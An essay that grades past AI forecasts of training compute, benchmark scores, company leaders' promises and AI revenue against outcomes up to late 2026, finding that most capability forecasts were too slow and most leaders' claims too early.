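In late 2022 Metaculus ran a forecasting tournament on 30 long-run statistics. It also put 20 of the questions to a group of professionals who were among the most accurate 2% of its forecasters. One of these 20 questions was about the highest estimated computation, in FLOP, used in a training run by certain years. When Metaculus published the results in February 2023, the professionals' median forecast for 2025 was 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the public forecast was 6.6 × 10²⁵.

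Grok 4 exceeded the professionals' forecast by a factor of about 17 and the public's by a factor of about 8. At fivefold growth a year, the professionals' forecast was about 21 months behind and the public's about 15. The record for training compute rises in jumps, so the exact dates differ a little from these figures. According to Epoch AI, Grok 3 became the first model with an estimate above 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025, so the record passed the public forecast at least ten months early.

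The professionals explained that they expected compute to double about every ten months and worried that developers would struggle to scale up by many more orders of magnitude. Doubling every ten months is 2.3-fold growth a year, less than half the actual rate. The professionals also knew that GPT-4 was coming but not how large it was. OpenAI released it six weeks after the report, and Epoch AI puts its training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which was already two-thirds of what the professionals expected for 2025.

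| Forecast | Outcome | Ratio of outcome to forecast | Time-shift error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2018 trend, extended to July 2025: 2.4 × 10³¹ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.00002 | 4.4 years late |
| Cotra in 2020: a $1 billion run by 2025 | About $300–500 million | 0.3–0.5 | 10–17 months late |
| Cotra in 2020: 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP (implied by her assumptions) | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.25 | 2 months early |
| Metaculus professionals: 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 17 | 21 months early |
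| Metaculus public forecast: 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 | 10–15 months early |

For comparison, Aschenbrenner's forecast of world AI investment was 8 to 13 months too slow, and the stock analysts' forecasts were 7 or 8 months too slow. The comparison is a little unfair to Cotra, who was forecasting five years ahead, while Aschenbrenner and the analysts were forecasting at most two and a half years ahead. It is fairer to the Metaculus professionals, who were forecasting about three years ahead and still missed by more than Aschenbrenner and the analysts did.

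### How outsiders estimate training compute

The outcomes in the table are also estimates. In 2018 OpenAI estimated the compute used to train AlexNet in the two usual ways, by counting the arithmetic and by working from the hardware, and compared the results. The network went through 1.2 million images 90 times, with 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image. Counting two operations per step, and tripling the total to include the work of correcting the network, gives about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Two chips running for five to six days at an assumed third of their top speed give about the same total. OpenAI aimed to be within a factor of two or three of the true figure.

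Both methods need facts that many developers no longer publish. ByteDance's Doubao-pro is one of the easier cases because Epoch AI could work from its parameter count and training data size. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI had little more than Anthropic's comment that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Its estimate ranges from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a factor of nine, or 16 months of growth at the recent rate. The uncertainty about this one model is as large as the public forecast's error for 2025.

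Claude Opus 4's training compute was even harder to estimate. Epoch AI started from its estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier and smaller model, and reasoned that Opus 4 must have used more. It arrived at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and labelled the figure "speculative".

Even with errors of this size, the forecasts in the table would still be too low. If Grok 4 took only a third of the estimated compute, the record would still be almost six times the professionals' median and 2.5 times the public forecast. Such errors matter more when a forecast is close to the result, and Metaculus has given two very different results for the same past forecast. In one version of its question *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training*, which it opened in 2021, the median for one date was about 17,000 petaflop/s-days and the final result was 13,500. Another version gives the result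 as 321,000. The forecast was slightly too high if the result was 13,500, but too low by a factor of 19 if it was 321,000. Both versions show the same positive score for accuracy, which fits the lower number much better.

Future questions may be harder to settle. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. The organisers rely on the developer's own statement if there is one. Otherwise they use Epoch AI's estimate, even if Epoch AI calls it speculative, or consult experts if Epoch AI has stopped making estimates. They cancel the question if they learn that someone trained such a model before it opened.

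Many forecasts in this area depend on the same database. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* takes its figures from Epoch AI and separates totals reported by developers from Epoch AI's estimates. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which forecasts how many models will exceed various compute thresholds by 2028, also uses Epoch AI's data. Forecasts that agree with the database therefore don't independently confirm one another. The official record can also stay unchanged if a developer keeps a very large run secret.

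### Why the record has stood since Grok 4

In September 2026, 14 months after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run. At four- to fivefold growth a year, the record should have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, another very large model from early 2025, doesn't affect this comparison, because Epoch AI puts it at roughly the same scale as Grok 3.

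Developers had enough chips for a larger run. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month*, expected Colossus 2 to have more than twice the capacity of December 2025's largest site by the end of 2026. Twenty runs of GPT-4's size total 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the December 2025 site could match Grok 4's total training compute in about five weeks. With twice the capacity, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would also take about five weeks. Lee was counting many separate runs, and a single run of that size would use the chips less efficiently, but even at half the efficiency it would take less than three months.

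If nobody has trained a much larger model, it is probably because developers preferred to use their chips for other things. Developers first pretrain a model to predict huge amounts of text, then refine it in post-training, for example by having it attempt many problems and rewarding the successful attempts. They have moved compute towards post-training, and they also need chips to serve their users and test new methods. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that companies are spending heavily on experiments to find the best way to train. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said that a company wants to be sure of its algorithms before it commits to a long and expensive run.

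Competitors also had little reason to copy Grok 4's size. It had more pretraining data than any earlier model, but Transformer notes that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that xAI's algorithms were worse than its rivals'.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted the shift away from pretraining, and predicted that the leading company would devote 35% of its compute to research experiments. This shift has made the largest run a poorer guide to how much compute a developer puts into its models. Epoch AI now also estimates the total compute that five leading developers use for research, training and serving users, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

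The other explanation is secrecy. Someone may well have completed a larger run without disclosing its size, and Epoch AI can't list a run it has no way to estimate. The evidence doesn't show how much of the apparent pause is real.

### Epoch AI's projection for 2030

Epoch AI has estimated how large a training run the power supply would allow by 2030, whether or not a developer chooses to attempt one that large. A single campus of 1 to 5 gigawatts could support a run of between 10²⁸ and 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A developer that spread the run across several American sites could use 2 to 45 gigawatts, enough for 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP if the connections between sites were fast enough.

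Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from 2025, extends the trend instead. If the trend holds, the largest models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times the compute of the largest models of 2025 and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Starting from Grok 4, that increase gives 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Metaculus members expected less compute. When their question on maximum compute closed in March 2025, the median forecast for the end of 2030 was about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 6 × 10²⁶ to almost 10²⁹.

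The record for the largest known training run is behind the trend but can still reach Epoch AI's forecast range. It would have to double every year from September 2026 to the end of 2030 to reach 10²⁸ FLOP, and grow fivefold every year, with no further pauses, to reach 5 × 10²⁹.

Growth may also slow because runs can't keep getting longer. Epoch AI found that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and it expects them to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. Once runs stop getting longer, annual growth would fall from fivefold to about 2.9-fold, unless developers made up the difference with more chips. At that rate from September 2026, the record would reach about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the end of 2030, which is a tenth of the trend projection but still within the range that one campus could support.

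An earlier test will come in June 2027, the deadline in the RAND Forecasting Initiative question. Epoch AI's trend implied that the first run of 10²⁷ FLOP would come around the end of 2025.

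## What was AI expected to do, and when did it do it?

Capability forecasts have been wrong in both directions, as forecasts of the largest training run were. People who predicted test scores or mathematical discoveries usually underestimated progress, in one case by almost three decades. Company leaders who predicted when AI would take over some kind of work usually gave a date that was too early.

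### The MATH and MMLU forecasts of 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks in June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The two best known are MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. Between 60 and 70 people made forecasts through Hypermind, a website that pays for accurate predictions.

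The best score on MATH was then 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025, and even that seemed high to Steinhardt. On 30 June 2022, a Google model called Minerva scored 50.3%, nearly the score forecast for 2025. By June 2023 the record was 69.6%, above the 52% forecast for two years later.

The error in the 2022 forecast depends on how a sudden jump is treated. The record had been about 7% until the day the forecast came due, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. If the improvement is instead spread evenly, in log-odds, over the months since the forecast was made, the forecast was about eight months too slow.

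The forecasters may not have tried very hard, because the prizes averaged only about $80 per person for each benchmark. But Steinhardt had also paid a group of experienced forecasters about $2,500 for a separate forecast of the 2026 MATH score. They gave only about a one-in-four chance that it would be higher than the score Minerva reached in 2022.

Errors on the other three benchmarks were smaller. On MMLU, the forecast for June 2022 was 57.1% and the result was 67.5%, an error of about five months at the following year's rate of improvement. On a test of video recognition, the forecast was 73.0% and the result was 75.3%. On a test of recognising images altered to fool the system, the forecast was 70.4% and the result was 66.6%, so progress was slower than the forecasters expected.

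Some forecasters did much better in the next round, after they had seen Minerva's score. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared several groups' forecasts with the best scores of June 2023 (69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU). Hypermind's forecasters were too low on MMLU again, with a July 2022 median of 72.5%, about nine months behind actual progress. But Metaculus members and Steinhardt himself, who also forecast that July, came close on both benchmarks. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. He had also foreseen that most of the gain on MMLU would come from larger general-purpose models. He acknowledged that two results can't prove that anyone is good at forecasting, but people could evidently predict some benchmark scores a year ahead.

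### Famous problems in mathematics

AI Impacts regularly asks researchers who have published at leading AI conferences when AI will reach various milestones. One is solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven that each carry a $1 million prize). AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the survey from December 2024. The median date respondents gave for such a solution was about 2054, according to the writer Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

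AI solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, in September 2026. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists it with the Erdős unit distance conjecture and, most recently, the Riemann hypothesis among the old problems that mathematicians settled that year with substantial help from AI. The researchers had looked 30 years ahead, and their forecast was about 28 years too late.

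The way AI Impacts asks its questions explains only part of this error. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that each respondent to the 2023 survey considered four tasks, so each task received about 250 estimates. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it in less than a year, whether or not the lab chose to. By that definition, AI may have been able to solve such a problem some time before September 2026, which would make the error slightly larger.

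The wording of the questions had a big effect on the answers. Half the respondents estimated the probability that AI would reach a milestone by given years, and the other half estimated the years by which the probability would reach given levels. For when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, the first group's 50% date was 34 years away and the second group's was 17. If the answers to the mathematics question differed by the same ratio, the second group would have answered roughly 2044, which is still 18 years too late.

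The researchers' estimate had also moved in the wrong direction, becoming four years later in a single year. In the 2023 edition, they had expected a solution in 27 years, or about 2050. They had also expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis qualifies, so that forecast was about 19 years too late.

Other experts were closer but still expected a long wait. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, universities and policy. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus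 called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

Many computer scientists once used the Millennium problems as shorthand for the distant future. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that it would be time to panic about AI when it started solving them.

### Test scores on the LEAP panel

LEAP also asks superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts, and Todd joined the panel in August 2025. He has since compared the panel's forecasts, including his own, with the results. On the benchmarks he discusses, almost everyone predicted slower progress than actually occurred.

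FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. Todd forecast a best score of 32% at the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel expected. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, so his forecast was at least a year too slow. The best score reached 94% by September 2026, and he had expected 97% in 2030. An accurate forecast was possible, at least over a shorter period, since the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40% in the survey that Epoch AI analysed.

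The panel did even worse on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, reports forecasts collected between 20 November and 20 December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on the hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast. Todd, who had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. The two reported scores may differ because the set of problems changes over time.

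This jump looks larger than it was because the hard set had only 15 problems. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that when the survey opened, each of the top four models had solved one problem, but not all the same one, so together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, two more than those four models combined, while the best single score rose from 7% to 33%. The experts' forecast of 14% amounted to one more correct answer in a year.

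METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the time horizon. Most of the panel expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April, eight months early. Todd had forecast six hours for the end of the year, which still looked about right in October. Later forecasts also underestimated progress. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits predictions from mid-January. One of them, the full-year forecast for the 50% time horizon, already looked too low by early March.

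Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and that AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. He attributes many of his own errors to often choosing a number halfway between the old trend and the faster one since 2024, because he wasn't sure the faster one would last. His ranges were better than his medians. The outcome fell within his range for three of his five formal forecasts, and the other two forecasts were much too slow.

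Some forecasts that AI would still fail at a task have also been wrong. In 2023 Jessica Taylor predicted that AI in 2025 would be unable to solve a kind of word puzzle that people find easy, such as writing a 20-word sequence with exactly two words repeated twice in a row and two repeated three times. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor marks the prediction as false and attributes the error to underestimating reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

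### What company leaders promised

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be "writing 90% of the code" within three to six months. He added that in twelve months we might be in "a world where AI is writing essentially all of the code". He didn't say whose code he meant.

The six months ended in September 2025. A month later, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, tested a generous reading of the forecast that applied it only to Anthropic. It concluded that AI was not writing 90% of the code even there. The blog Daring Fireball had saved Amodei's words to laugh at a year later, but its *Claim Chowder* (2026) judged that he had been wrong only because his remarks were "too facile", and that the 90% figure might well be true of lines of code. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code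 at the leading AI companies. That still falls short of what many people took Amodei to mean, which was the code in all the world's software.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, gave filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms as examples of such tasks.

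A year later, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that this had not happened. Programmers had very capable agents, but nobody had produced an equivalent for other kinds of work. In one example, ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes trying and failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Altman had written "may", so he was not strictly wrong, but a reader who planned for agents across the office in 2025 would have been disappointed. Agents have improved a great deal since. METR reported in November 2026 that public models had 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours, though it measured them largely on software tasks.

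Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions, counts this as a miss, along with the forecasts by Amodei and Altman. By late 2026 AI had proved theorems that no human mathematician had been able to prove, but it was still worse than most people at many ordinary tasks, and there is no agreed test for "smarter". By September 2026 the website had settled five forecasts and counted only one as correct, the forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025.

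Todd is less critical of company leaders, whom he considers only a little too optimistic. He thinks a forecaster would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever they promised in six months would take six to eighteen. Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code fits this rule if he meant code at AI companies. It was false after seven months but plausible after twelve, and the eighteen months don't end until September 2026. The forecast doesn't fit the rule if he meant all software.

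Altman was writing about a period of up to a year, so the same proportions would extend his forecast to about the end of 2027. Programmers got their agents on time, but most other office workers still didn't have them in late 2026. Musk's forecast can't be used to test the rule. Todd based the rule on the past 18 months, and an older entry on AI Forecast Ledger suggests that it may not apply outside that period. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021, but hospitals still employ them.

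The rule is also easy to satisfy, because it allows up to three times the predicted time and Todd proposed it after he knew the outcomes. It works best for coding and mathematics, where a computer can often check whether the AI succeeded.

### Aschenbrenner on capability and revenue

Aschenbrenner's essay made claims about both test scores and jobs. In his best-known capability forecast, he called it "strikingly plausible" that models will be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027 (Axios, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024). That deadline is still a year away.

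*How did Leopold do?*, an evaluation from March 2026, found that benchmark results had broadly met Leopold Aschenbrenner's expectations and that agents' use of tools was on track. But the "drop-in coworker", an AI that a company could put to work like a new employee, had not arrived, and neither had the shocking leap in ability that he described. He had also predicted that companies would struggle for a while to fit AI into their work, and they did. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* graded eight of his major predictions in mid-2026 and found only one clearly wrong, which was that open-source models, which anyone can download and run, would fall away.

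Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast, which is easy to misread, was for a single big technology company, such as Google, Microsoft or Meta. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he asked when one would reach a $100 billion run rate (current revenue scaled up to a full year) from AI. He started from $10 billion in early 2025 and doubled it every six months, an extrapolation he called very naive. On those assumptions, the run rate would be $80 billion in mid-2026 and reach $100 billion that autumn. *How did Leopold do?* summarises the forecast as $100 billion by mid-2026, and finds that actual revenue was somewhat lower.

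He argued that the figure was possible because Microsoft Office had roughly 350 million paying subscribers. If a third of them paid $100 a month for an AI add-on, the add-on would bring in about $140 billion a year. He thought it was very doable, within a couple of years, to build models that justified that price by saving an average worker a few hours a month.

No AI developer had reached $100 billion in annualized revenue by mid-2026, the date Aschenbrenner forecast, leaving aside Google and Microsoft, whose AI revenue is hard to separate from the rest of their business. Anthropic's annualized revenue was around $65 billion in September, according to Todd. If it doubles every six months, the rate Aschenbrenner assumed, it will reach $100 billion around the turn of the year, about six months later than he forecast. If he had meant the whole sector, he would have been about right, because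 OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July.

The superforecasters on LEAP expected the total for those two companies to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, which was at least five months too late. Todd's median forecast for the leading developers was $225 billion, which he now thinks may be too high.

### Tests, practical work and the economy

In the table, an "early" outcome means that the forecast was too slow.

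| Forecast | Outcome | Time-shift error |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind in 2021: 12.7% on MATH in June 2022 | 50.3% | About 8 months early |
| Hypermind in 2021: 52% on MATH in June 2025 | 50.3% in June 2022, 69.6% by June 2023 | 2–3 years early |
| Hypermind in 2021: 57.1% on MMLU in June 2022 | 67.5% | About 5 months early |
| AI researchers in 2024: a Millennium-type problem by about 2054 | Solved in September 2026 | About 28 years early |
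| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025 | At least 12 months early |
| LEAP's median expert: 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 | At least 33% around the end of 2025 | About 12 months early |
| LEAP's median expert: 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2030 | At least 33% around the end of 2025 | About 5 years early |
| Most of LEAP: 80% time horizon of 3 hours at the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 | 8 months early |
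| LEAP's superforecasters: $90 billion run rate for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | At least 5 months early |
| Aschenbrenner: $100 billion run rate for one company in mid-2026 | About $65 billion at Anthropic in September 2026 | About 6 months late if growth continues |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | Not at Anthropic by October 2025, plausible there by March 2026 | Late by 1 to 6 months at AI companies, by more elsewhere |
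| Altman: agents join the workforce in 2025 | Only in programming | On time for programming, late for other work |
| Musk: AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | No agreed test | Late, by an unknown amount |

An event can't happen before someone forecasts it, so a forecast can be too slow by at most its own length. The 30-year forecast could therefore miss by 28 years, and the short ones by only a few months. The panel's forecast of the time horizon was off by eight months, about the same as the stock analysts' forecast of cloud companies' spending. The longer forecasts show the difference between investment and capability more clearly. Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast of AI investment in 2026 was 8 to 13 months too slow, while LEAP's median expert expected AI to take five years to reach a result on LiveCodeBench Pro that it reached almost immediately.

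Panels and surveys produced most of the forecasts of AI test results, which tended to be too low. People who sell AI made most of the forecasts about practical work, which tended to be too high. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, believes the need to raise money has pushed AI leaders into unrealistic promises. When the LEAP panel forecast practical work, its forecast was again too low. Most members expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. So the slow arrival of agents outside programming does not show that forecasts of practical work are generally too optimistic.

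Revenue forecasts followed a third pattern, missing by around half a year, some too early and some too late. Forecasts for the wider economy were more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and so far they have been right. Some of them may have been right for the wrong reason, since they also expected AI to be much less capable than it is.

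Inventions normally take a long time to affect the economy. The newsletter Understanding AI cites the economist Paul David's work on electric motors, which went on sale in the 1880s but didn't become common in factories until the 1920s. Steam-powered factories drove all their machines from one large shaft, so owners had to redesign the building before they could benefit from a small motor at each workstation.

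The newsletter cites a 2025 MIT study as another example of the same problem. The study found that 95% of company pilot projects using custom-built AI tools failed, and that companies found these tools hard to fit into the way they already worked. Pilots that used general-purpose models such as ChatGPT succeeded 40% of the time. Critics of AI often quote the 95% figure as the failure rate for company pilots in general.

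## When the same people forecast both, which did they get right?

So far, the two kinds of forecast have mostly come from different people. Stock analysts forecast capital expenditure, panels and survey respondents forecast test scores, and company leaders forecast what AI would do to jobs. If the analysts came closer than the panels, that may be because they had better information or were forecasting over a shorter period, rather than because spending is easier to forecast than capability.

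A fairer comparison uses forecasts of inputs and capability that the same people made at the same time, ideally under one scoring rule. The forecasters' skill and information are then the same for both, so most of the remaining difference in accuracy comes from the questions. Four groups nearly meet these conditions: members of Metaculus, the participants in a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the respondents to a survey about 2025, and AI Futures Project in its AI 2027 scenario. Only AI Futures Project clearly did better on inputs than on capability.

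### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned a forecasting tournament on AI progress from Metaculus, with prize money for accuracy. Its 111 questions covered periods from six months to more than six years ahead, and by June 2023, 69 had clear answers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) used those 69 to check whether the forecasters tended to expect too much or too little progress.

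For each question, Metaculus combines its members' forecasts into one probability distribution. Prieto looked up the percentile of that distribution at which the true answer fell. An answer at the 90th percentile means that the forecasters had put 90% of their probability on lower values, so their forecast was too low. If a crowd has no bias, these percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 100 over many questions.

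Across all 69 questions, a statistical test found no overall tendency to forecast too high or too low, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in compute and in the number of new research papers. The difference between their errors on benchmarks and on compute was too large to be explained by chance. Their forecasts of economic indicators, such as the stock market value of technology companies, were also slightly too high, though chance could explain that.

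This is nearly the reverse of the common view that compute forecasts came true or were too low. But not all the compute questions were good measures of the computing power available for AI. Some asked how much performance a dollar would buy in the best graphics chips, which matters for AI. Others asked about the combined speed of the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. Prieto points out that scientists use most of those machines for numerical simulations, and that some of the fastest don't even contain the type of chip that AI developers use.

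One Metaculus question of this kind was about the total speed of all 500 machines. The median forecast for one date was 4.07 exaFLOPS (billion billion operations a second), and the result was 3.04, a quarter lower. The total had passed the forecast level by the next date, when it was 4.86. A slow year for scientific supercomputers is very weak evidence of what AI companies were building.

A percentile also doesn't show the size of an error. For one tournament question, forecasters predicted the value of an image-recognition index in June 2021. The result was 120.9, less than 5% above their median forecast of 115.5, but it fell at the 96th percentile because they had been so sure that the index would barely move. They were overconfident about that benchmark, but their median was accurate enough for planning.

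The tournament therefore shows whether the crowd tended to guess too high or too low on each kind of question, but not that it was more accurate on one of them. The biggest surprises included compute, benchmarks and economic indicators. When the forecasters guessed too high, they usually missed by a lot, with the true value falling below the 10th percentile of their distribution more often than between the 10th and the 50th. Their overall accuracy was poor. They averaged 0.70 on a scale where spreading probability evenly over every allowed answer scores zero, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on Metaculus. They did no worse on longer-range questions.

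Forecasters did better on an earlier, smaller set of Metaculus questions from late 2019 and early 2020. Leading Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts answered these questions, averaging 1.77 on the numerical ones. Prieto found no bias in their forecasts, but only 34 questions had resolved, too few to separate compute from benchmarks. Most questions in both sets came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after, so they hardly test how well people foresaw the boom in AI investment.

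### Superforecasters in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) included much more direct questions about AI spending. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs LEAP, held the tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Participants worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and revised their forecasts. The organisers wanted to know whether people who disagreed about the risk of human extinction could persuade one another, and they rewarded arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

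The superforecasters' median forecast for compute spending on the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and actual spending had passed that by 2023, according to Hadshar in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Hadshar also compares the forecast with Epoch AI's estimate of $60 million for 2023 in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*.

If the record cost then grew 2.4-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured, it was between $140 million and $240 million at the end of 2024. Metaculus recorded $178 million in its own question on the most expensive run, which is within that range. The superforecasters' forecast was therefore too low by a factor of four to seven, and about two years behind.

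GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, two months before the superforecasters made their forecast. The record training cost has risen roughly tenfold since then, which implies that GPT-4 cost between $30 million and $50 million. If so, the superforecasters' figure for the end of 2024 was roughly what OpenAI had already spent, and their forecast allowed for almost no growth. They couldn't have known this, because OpenAI didn't release the model until March 2023.

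Each team had to write a summary of its arguments. Many took the current cost and multiplied it by a modest factor. Some thought that training costs had stayed at about $10 million for several years, and that Meta and Google were cutting back. Others argued that developers were running out of text to train on, and one team wrote that GPT-4 "will likely not be significantly larger than Chinchilla", a language model DeepMind had published earlier that year. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took more than 60 times as much compute as GPT-3.

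The forecasters who gave higher numbers started from how much a large technology company could afford, or how much governments had spent on projects like the Manhattan Project, instead of multiplying current costs. They assumed that spending would climb quickly towards those levels.

The superforecasters didn't expect growth to pick up later either. Their forecasts for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending on the largest experiment would grow by 6% to 11% a year. Epoch AI's model at the time assumed 34% to 91%, and growth of 2.4-fold a year is equivalent to 140%. The superforecasters also underestimated how much computing a dollar would buy. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate was already outside their 90% range for the end of 2024, although that question was about a chip's retail price, not the cost of an actual training run.

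The same people also forecast how good AI would become. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* gives the probabilities they assigned to the results that occurred. QuALITY is a reading-comprehension test with long passages.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | AI experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
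| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four failures are correlated, because anyone who underestimated how quickly language models would improve was likely to be too low on all of them. Still, giving a 2.3% chance to something that happened within three years is a serious error for people whose reputation depends on good probabilities.

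The same forecasters underestimated both AI investment and AI capability but were too optimistic about clean energy, so a general scepticism about new technology doesn't explain their low AI forecasts. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram, and the actual cost was $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

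The tournament results can't show which error was larger, because the spending forecast is a median in dollars and the capability forecasts are probabilities. The groups were also small, with only about 32 superforecasters and at most 21 experts of all kinds answering the spending question. But nothing in these results suggests that the superforecasters found spending easier to predict than capability.

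Over all 38 questions that had resolved by September 2025, the typical individual forecaster did worse than an algorithm that extended the current trend, and worse than one that assumed nothing would change. The median of the group's forecasts was much more accurate, but still didn't beat the trend algorithm. The algorithms did well partly because some questions were about things like nuclear weapons, where the safe answer was that nothing would happen. For the cost of training, a forecast of no change would have been even worse than $35 million.

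### The survey about 2025

The website AI Digest recruited 421 people, mainly on X and through its newsletter, for a survey on how AI would develop in 2025. Almost three-quarters said they had worked or studied in AI, most of them for five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and AI Futures Project.

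The table converts each error into months, using that quantity's growth over the year. RE-Bench is a set of open-ended machine-learning problems on which a human expert's solution scores 1. OSWorld is a test of simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document.

| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast | Result | Time-shift error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Less than 1 month early |
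| FrontierMath | 2% or 24% | 40% | 40.7% | Less than 1 month early |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 3 months early |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 6 months early |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% or 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 5–13 months late |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $6.4 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 5 months early |

The higher starting values for FrontierMath and SWE-bench are the scores of OpenAI's o3. The RE-Bench result comes from only one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven problems, so a better score may have been possible.

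Epoch AI concluded that the respondents were mostly right about benchmarks but had mixed results on AI's effects in the world, and that their most striking error was on revenue. Measured in months, however, the revenue error was no larger than the errors on Cybench and SWE-bench.

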